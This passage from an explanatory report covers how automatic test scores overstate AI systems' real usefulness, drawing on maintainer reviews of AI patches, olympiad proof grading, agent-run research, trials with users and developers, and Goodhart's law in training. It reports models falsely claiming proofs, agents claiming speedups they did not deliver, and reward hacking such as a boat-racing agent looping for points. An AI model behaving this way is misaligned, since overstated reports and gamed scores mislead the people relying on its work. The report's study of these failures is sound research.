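There is also good evidence that systems lose track of information. One *SciCode* problem specifies an unusual version of a numerical method. All three models that Hu and colleagues examined used the textbook version when they had no expert explanations, but followed the instructions when the explanation repeated the equations at the step that needed them. Astra had a similar weakness. It avoided hidden hazards on all 30 attempts at a navigation task but failed all 60 attempts at two tasks in which the objects it had to remember moved. Those two tasks also require more difficult handling, so memory may not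 be the only reason it failed.

Weak checking is common, but nobody has shown how many failures better checking would prevent. In 271 of 300 cooking attempts, a robot system called InternW0 turned on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. Astra gave up in 459 of its 589 failed attempts, often after the software that plans its movements had rejected a request. In 264 of them, it had used no more than 100 of its 150 permitted decisions. *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports little effort to repair mistakes. None of these studies compares a system with an otherwise identical one that checks its work.

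There is least evidence that coordination is a separate problem. Tests with two-step questions provide some, because they include only cases in which the model could answer both parts separately, but such questions are very different from jobs that take hours. Huang and colleagues plan a more direct test, in which they will give a robot the information it would otherwise have to remember, scripted versions of the movements, or both. If the robot still fails with both, neither memory nor movement can be the reason.

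## Expert review of work that passed automatic tests

To measure a coverage gap, someone has to judge the whole result, including anything the checks leave out. Open-source software suits this because every project has *maintainers*, who decide which changes to its code to accept. Developers call a proposed change a *pull request* or a *patch*, and accepting one *merging* it. Automatic tests usually check only whether the new code works. A maintainer may also want the code to come with its own tests and documentation, and to be written so that other people can work on it later.

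### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared the two standards on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects that had also been part of METR's trial of AI tools with experienced developers. The maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. It passed all of an issue's tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points.

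METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, each for a different issue, and looked for five kinds of problem. They excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online. None of the 15 patches was ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
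| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four patches that passed the tests still didn't do its main job properly. In other respects, the patches that passed had nearly as many problems as the ones that failed, so in this small sample, passing was a weak sign of good documentation or style. All 15 patches had at least three of the five problems.

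These patches still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair each of the four that passed, or about a third of the average time for writing a solution from scratch. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its researchers compared each patch with the human solution but didn't ask the developers who wrote that solution.

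Four patches are also far too few to show how often passing patches are ready to merge. If each had a probability *p* of being ready, the chance that none of the four was ready would be (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 53%. The result is therefore compatible with about half of all passing patches being ready to merge. Both projects are unusually strict, and METR expects agents might do better where standards for documentation and style are lower.

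### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers reviewed AI patches. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark counts an issue as solved if the patch passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

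The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad, and METR adjusts for this.

Suppose a model attempts 100 issues and 60 of its patches pass the tests. METR counts the other 40 as rejected. The maintainers accept 24 of the 60, for a raw acceptance rate of 24%. But they would accept only about 68 of 100 human patches, so METR divides 24% by 0.68 and gets an adjusted rate of 35%. The test pass rate needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjustment shrinks the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 36 percentage points to 25.

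In the real data, the raw gap averaged 34.9 points and the adjusted gap 24.2. These figures imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 33% on adjusted acceptance. Maintainers would thus have rejected about 42% of the passing patches for reasons other than noise, a share METR describes as roughly half.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones in the example, only about 31 of the 60 passing patches would be good, instead of 35, and the true gap would be larger than METR's figure. The gap would be smaller if the tests failed some good patches, since METR assumes that no maintainer would merge a patch that failed them. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

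The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing patches that the maintainers said didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had quality as their only problem, an improvement that the acceptance rate alone doesn't show.

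The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference dropped to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

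*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that a flat line fits the same acceptance rates better than a rising one and concludes that models' programming ability hadn't improved for over a year. But five models are too few to tell slow progress from none, and the change in the reasons for rejection suggests that the later models had improved.

Each agent submitted its work once, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The human patches had been through review before the projects merged them, so the study doesn't show how human first drafts would have done.

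### Were the maintainers noisy or fussy?

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and, going by METR's averages, about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests. If their decisions had simply been unpredictable, the two rates would have been about the same. Unpredictability can therefore account for only about 11 of the 35 points in the raw gap.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the resulting uncertainty. A reasonable range for the true rate is 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

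The blinding may have been imperfect. Maintainers could have remembered some of the human patches or recognised an AI model's style, and either might have biased them in favour of the human patches.

Fussiness is harder to rule out than noise, because a maintainer can be consistent about things that most users don't care about. To test for it, METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. When it counted every patch rated at 80% or more as a success, 85% of the human patches qualified and the raw gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the raw gap therefore comes from patches that maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready. The maintainers were lenient in one respect, because METR asked them to ignore missing tests. In the August study, all four of the passing patches were missing tests.

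Outcomes after a merge depend less on anyone's taste. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. This suggests that the agents' work had more faults, although agents and people may have worked on different kinds of change. About 70% of the fixes to the agents' merged work came from the same agent that wrote it.

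A maintainer's approval is better evidence than a test score, but maintainers can also approve work that doesn't do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents claimed made a program faster. Only 18 delivered the claimed speedup on the main workload, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Of the 28 patches that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence of a speedup.

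### Newer models

SWE-bench Verified can no longer distinguish the best models. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 5 passes 98% of the issues that take a person less than 15 minutes and 90% of those that take one to four hours. These scores alone don't show how many of the model's patches a maintainer would merge. *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that nobody had reviewed patches from models after Sonnet 4.5 as carefully as METR had, and it seems that nobody has directly repeated METR's study since.

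FrontierCode comes closest to this kind of review. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, makes it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers wrote the criteria, with about 40 hours of work per task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading with hidden tests and a rubric that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing code, style and the project's conventions. Unlike the maintainers in METR's study, these maintainers don't review each patch, but they decided in advance what would make them refuse one.

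The results suggest that a lot of work still falls short of this standard. Dr. Web's *Schreibt KI wirklich guten Code?* reported that in June 2026 the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the easiest of the three sets. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Some rivals drop much further. Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, falls from 47.5% to 26.3%.

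These figures are weighted scores, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. But a solution with a blocking fault scores zero and no solution can score more than 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have avoided every blocking fault on at least 45.5% of the tasks. The published scores don't show how many of the same patches would have passed the tests alone, so they can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. They show only that strong models still often fail on harder work.

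### Right answers and full proofs

Mathematics has a similar gap between automatic grading and expert review. Many competitions ask only for a final answer, which a script can compare with the correct one. A proof must justify every step, so someone who understands the argument has to read it.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six proof problems worth seven points each. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts graded each proof. At the time, the leading models matched top human competitors in contests that marked only final answers. On the Olympiad, the best model scored 12.6 out of 42 points (30%), and seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

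Part of this difference arises because the Olympiad is harder than the final-answer contests that students qualify through. Petrov and colleagues didn't grade the same solutions both ways. But the experts also found faults that checking final answers can't reveal. The most common was flawed logic, and models often called a crucial step trivial without justifying it. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human competitors usually know when they haven't.

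The best models closed most of this gap within about a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives results for the 2026 Olympiad alongside an average for final-answer contests.

| Model | Final answers | Olympiad proofs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

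GPT-5.5's final-answer average includes problems chosen for being very hard for models, so its higher proof score doesn't necessarily mean that proofs are easier for it. On the ordinary contests, it scores 97% on final answers, about the same as on proofs. But Opus 4.6 scores slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on answers and 14 points lower on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results show that good answers didn't guarantee good proofs even in 2026.

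Models also remain poor at recognising when a statement is false and so cannot be proved. In another test, *Beyond Benchmarks* took results from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 38% and Opus 4.6 in under 5%. A mathematician who uses such a model still has to check its proofs, however well it does in competitions.

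By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. FrontierMath grades final answers, so the score doesn't directly measure skill at writing proofs. OpenAI also says Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems, which would be stronger evidence of that skill if mathematicians have checked the arguments.

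Expert grading of proofs may become cheaper as model judges improve. In 2025, model judges inflated some scores by a factor of up to 22. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares grades for three 2026 models, and for each one the combined verdict of three model judges came within a point of the final human-reviewed score. The human review came after the model grading, which may have brought the scores closer together. Among the individual judges, GPT-5.4 came just as close as the three combined, but Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 59% when the reviewed score was 47%.

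### Research papers

No test suite can determine whether a research paper is worth publishing, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked researchers to grade an agent's attempt at a question the researchers had already worked on. The study used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question of each paper, with six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional computing power for experiments.

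The agents managed the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Each of these engineering steps would probably have scored well on an automatic check, but the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

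The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But when early experiments failed, the agents relied on small or hand-picked data and gave up on their most ambitious ideas too quickly. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried a few ways to detect changed data, found that none worked, and argued that no such method could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

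Unlike the agents in METR's study, these agents could revise their work. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The chance to revise didn't solve the problem here. However, the AI reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and a human supervisor might have made it clearer which ones mattered most.

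Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures. This agent did find real data, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for larger experiments.

There are good reasons to suspect the reviewers of bias. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and some of them had co-written the study. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Peer review is noisy even without these problems. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them.

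However, bias and noise probably don't explain these two rejections. The AI reviewers had no earlier paper to defend, and they made similar criticisms. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review. But the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

The lack of a human comparison is a more serious weakness. The original authors spent months on their papers, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't give any human researcher the same question and six days. Two papers are also too few to establish a failure rate. By the same calculation as for METR's four patches, two rejections are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 78%.

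The agents' difficulties may be specific to this kind of work. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the older Claude Opus 4.6 used a similar setup to build and release an iPhone app. That project was also long, but it depended much less on deciding which questions were worth pursuing.

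## Trials and field data on final outcomes

Trials and field data can show whether people get better results by having an AI system, while experts who review the system's work can judge only whether it is good enough to use. Trials and field data include the steps where people tell the system what they need, decide which parts of its answer to trust, and pass the work on to others. They often show a large gain on an early measure, such as the amount of code written, and a much smaller gain, or none, on the result people wanted.

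Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that fills in expense claims, but repayments arrive no sooner than before. The agent may be getting amounts wrong, so claims still come back. The staff may be giving it the wrong receipts. Or the claims may be perfect, but the accounts department pays only once a month. A better agent would fix the wrong amounts and training might fix the wrong receipts, but neither would make the department pay more often. The company can't tell from repayment dates alone which problem it has.

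### Whole freelance projects

Researchers can test whether an AI system can do every step itself by giving it a complete job without help from a user. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received each project's brief and files. Evaluators then compared their work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

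At the benchmark's launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Agents have improved a lot on other long tasks since then, so this figure is a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with a separate rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where requirements are hard to write down. To deal with this coverage gap, they had people judge the whole result. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them.

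The benchmark leaves out projects that require contact with other people, so careless users and slow colleagues can't explain the low score. The agents couldn't do the whole job, but the score doesn't show how much time they might save a freelancer, because the benchmark counts nearly finished work as a failure.

### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the same language models alone and with users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

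The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group gave 600 answers.

| Who answered, and at what point | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
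| Model, at some point in a chat with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant, after the chat | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model. For example, if a third of the model users had named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

In 16 of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues read, participants first gave an incomplete description of the symptoms, although seven added more later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

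The loss was even larger after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The models were much weaker at choosing what to do. They chose the right response 56.3% of the time on their own. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Even if every participant had received and followed the advice the models gave on their own, participants' accuracy would have risen by only about 13 percentage points.

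Comparing the models alone with the models in use shows that the losses occurred in the interaction, but not how much the users and the models each contributed. Bean and colleagues came closer to separating the two contributions by having GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. But GPT-4o still has medical knowledge when told to act as if it has none, so it may have been better than most people at picking out the right suggestion.

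Exam scores didn't reveal the problem either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition, but participants using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants imagined symptoms instead of feeling them. The study also didn't measure anyone's health, so a correct answer is only an intermediate outcome.

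### Novices in a laboratory

Models also do well on written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 people access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 sessions over eight weeks.

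The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few completions, the result is consistent with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The model group seemed to make more partial progress than the internet group. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 steps within the tasks, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. On one whole task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

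After the trial, the researchers fitted a model to the pooled results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one. This analysis is also weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers hadn't planned it before the trial.

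The extra progress could still matter to safety evaluators, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, but the trial can't show whether they would.

Random assignment isolates the effect of having access to a model. But the models can't handle laboratory equipment, so nobody could test them alone. This makes it harder than in the medical trial to tell bad advice from poor use of good advice. One clue comes from a task on which the models often got technical details wrong. Participants who used them for it requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source, perhaps because they partly lacked physical skill, which is easier to learn from a video than from text.

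### Do programmers finish sooner?

Software development leaves detailed records, so researchers can follow the work through many stages. The simplest measure is how long a task takes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) of METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

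Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. A survey of these developers would therefore have shown a productivity gain, even though they were slower with AI.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *How much does AI impact development speed?* In their trial of 96 Google engineers, those with AI completed a complex task about 21% faster, though the margin of error was wide. The two trials used different tools, but familiarity with the code may also matter, since someone who has worked on a project for five years needs less help finding their way around it.

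Both trials used tools that are now old, so neither shows whether AI speeds up developers today. They isolate the effect of AI on time because they randomized when developers could use it. But bad prompts and bad code both add time, so the total doesn't show whether developers used the AI poorly or the AI produced poor work. The AI patches that METR reviewed needed repair even when they had passed the tests, so fixing the AI's work could have been part of the delay.

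### From code to software that people use

Developers can finish coding tasks sooner without shipping more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and measured output at six stages. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version of the software.

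The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Prediction for autocomplete | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
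| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

The last column adds effects from different groups of developers, so it doesn't describe any one observed group. The 180% increase in commits also includes the effect of agents that work alone. The 30% increase in releases doesn't, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't estimate how those agents affect releases. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145%, still almost five times the gain in releases.

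The release estimates are also less reliable than the others. They include only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Among agents that work alongside the developer, Claude Code increased releases by 29%, but the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. Suppose output at one stage rises by a factor of *A*, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then rises by a factor of

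G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the importance of the previous stage's output, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human effort. The autocomplete results fit best when θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25, which makes ρ −3. Applying the formula five times, starting with the gain in lines of code, gives the predictions in the table.

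With these values, *G* cannot exceed about 1.59. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most about 59%, because that stage also depends on human work.

The model fits well, but it assumes human bottlenecks, so the fit can't prove that they are the cause. AI may write longer code to do the same job, which would inflate the first row of the table. Longer code matters less for the fall from commits to releases, but a developer might put twice as many features into each release, which would give users more software without more releases.

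Poor AI output could produce the same pattern. If developers have to check AI code carefully because it is often wrong, review will hold up releases, but the remedy may be better AI instead of more reviewers. Demirer and colleagues' model allows for this, since better AI output needs less review, but their data can't separate the two causes.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. They can't tell whether this is because the new apps are worse or because people have no more time to look for apps than before. If time is the limit,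 even excellent AI-written apps wouldn't increase total use.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to additional output, because people would have written much of that code anyway. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has increased developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

### One company's target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at review. In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from before and after this announcement.

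The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The main estimate, which compares developers' output before and after they began using AI and removes the effect of company-wide changes, is a rise of 46%. Some other methods gave much smaller effects. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. This fits the contrast between the Google engineers and METR's experienced developers, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

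There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces to inflate the count after the company set a public target. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features rose along with the total. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose mainly after each developer started using AI.

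But a merged pull request was now less likely to have been reviewed by a person, and the official measure of output did not capture this change. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

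Any damage is hard to see. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss many faults, and the data don't show whether customers got better software.

Data from a single company provide some of the best evidence that human capacity limits the gains from AI. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. However, the company placed no limit on AI spending, so other companies may see smaller gains.

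Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. By June 2026, comments had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on the rest, so AI assistance on a particular change can't fully explain the decline.

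A company could test whether a shortage of reviewers is the bottleneck by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and leaving everyone's AI tools the same. If those teams shipped more working software than the others, the shortage must have been limiting their output. The test wouldn't show how much of the reviewers' work was necessary only because the AI made mistakes.

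## Training and selecting on partial scores

Few of the engineers whom He and colleagues studied seem to have gamed their public target for merged pull requests. AI models face far more pressure from a score. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model hundreds or thousands of times in whatever way raises its score, and developers then keep the version that scores best. Either step can create an optimisation gap.

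### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its relationship with the goal.

The *regressional* variant comes from noise. A score reflects both quality and error, so selecting for high scores also selects for favourable errors. If a developer tests a hundred versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually be due partly to luck.

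In the *extremal* variant, the relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails beyond it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that had to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. One of its scores measured how coherent the groups were. Smaller groups tend to be more coherent, so the agent kept adding groups until those at the deepest levels held one item each, which made the hierarchy unusable. The developers limited the number of levels and added a score for usability. Even then, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once in 15 runs, and the developers concluded that the criteria conflicted.

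The *causal* variant occurs when someone raises the measure directly and the goal doesn't improve as a result. Suppose the best answers in a benchmark tend to be long because people who know more have more to explain. Training a model to write longer answers won't give it more knowledge.

In the *adversarial* variant, someone whose aims differ from those of the measure's designers exploits the measure. Benchmark designers want to find out which model is best, but a company that wants to top the leaderboard may train its model on questions very similar to those in the test.

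These variants often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between the score and the goal may change abruptly.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a developer makes many versions of an agent. On average they would finish 50% of a customer's jobs, and this true rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer tests each version once on a benchmark whose random error has a standard deviation of 4 points, about what chance alone produces on 150 tasks if the agent has an even chance on each. If both are normally distributed and independent, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the true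 rate to expect behind any score:

expected true rate = average + (score − average) × Vq / (Vq + Ve)

Vq, the variance of true quality, is 9 here, and Ve, the variance of the error, is 16, so only 9/(9 + 16), or 36%, of a version's measured lead over the average reflects true quality.

| Versions tested | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.8% |
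| 100 | 62.5% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 55.8% |

With a hundred versions, the winner's score overstates its true rate by 8 points, even though the benchmark is right on average about any version the developer picks in advance. Choosing the winner still helps, since its true rate of 54.5% is better than 50%. The developer can estimate that rate with little extra work by testing the winner again on new tasks, where it should score about 54.5%. A retest wouldn't correct a lasting error, such as a grader scoring one version too high because of its style, because the same grader would repeat it.

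### When large errors are common

In that example, testing more versions always improves the expected result. This depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare.

Suppose instead that one version in a thousand also uses a trick that fools the grader, adding 40 points to its score without changing its work. A developer who tests 100 versions probably won't include one that uses the trick, and the winner's expected true rate is about 54%. A developer who tests 5,000 will almost certainly include several, one of them will win, and the expected true rate falls to about 52%. If the trick also lowered a version's true rate by 10 points, the winner among 5,000 would be worse than a version picked at random.

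*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the score as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, it finds only a very weak Goodhart effect. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal (in statistical terms, the error has a *heavier tail*), higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers.

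El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error was independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting on the score still improves the goal, although the score becomes useless for ranking the very best systems. They call this case benign. They also constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. In that case, a somewhat lighter tail made the goal fall faster because of how the error depended on the goal. So the weight of the tails matters a great deal but doesn't determine the outcome alone.

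In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They call for a limit on optimisation because a developer's objective leaves out many things that can go wrong, and nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. The theorems only partly support this conclusion, because they describe what happens as a score grows without bound, and the share of checks passed cannot exceed 100%. For a benchmark, it matters more how many of the ways to approach 100% involve doing the work.

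### Why developers reward partial progress

Developers accept these risks because a strict reward can teach a model almost nothing. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that earned more reward more likely. One common method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same task and calculates how far each one stands above or below the group:

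advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If an agent finishes a task 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no successes. If it finishes 0.1% of the time, the chance is 98%. When every attempt fails, they all get the same reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from 16 long and possibly expensive runs. With partial credit, an attempt that passes seven checks scores higher than one that passes three.

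An agent may find a way to collect partial rewards without finishing the task. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Maier and colleagues recount that the agent learned to loop endlessly, collecting rewards from checkpoints instead of finishing the race. If, for illustration, each loop earned 30 points and finishing earned 100 but ended the game, an agent with time for four loops would score more by looping (120 points) than by finishing.

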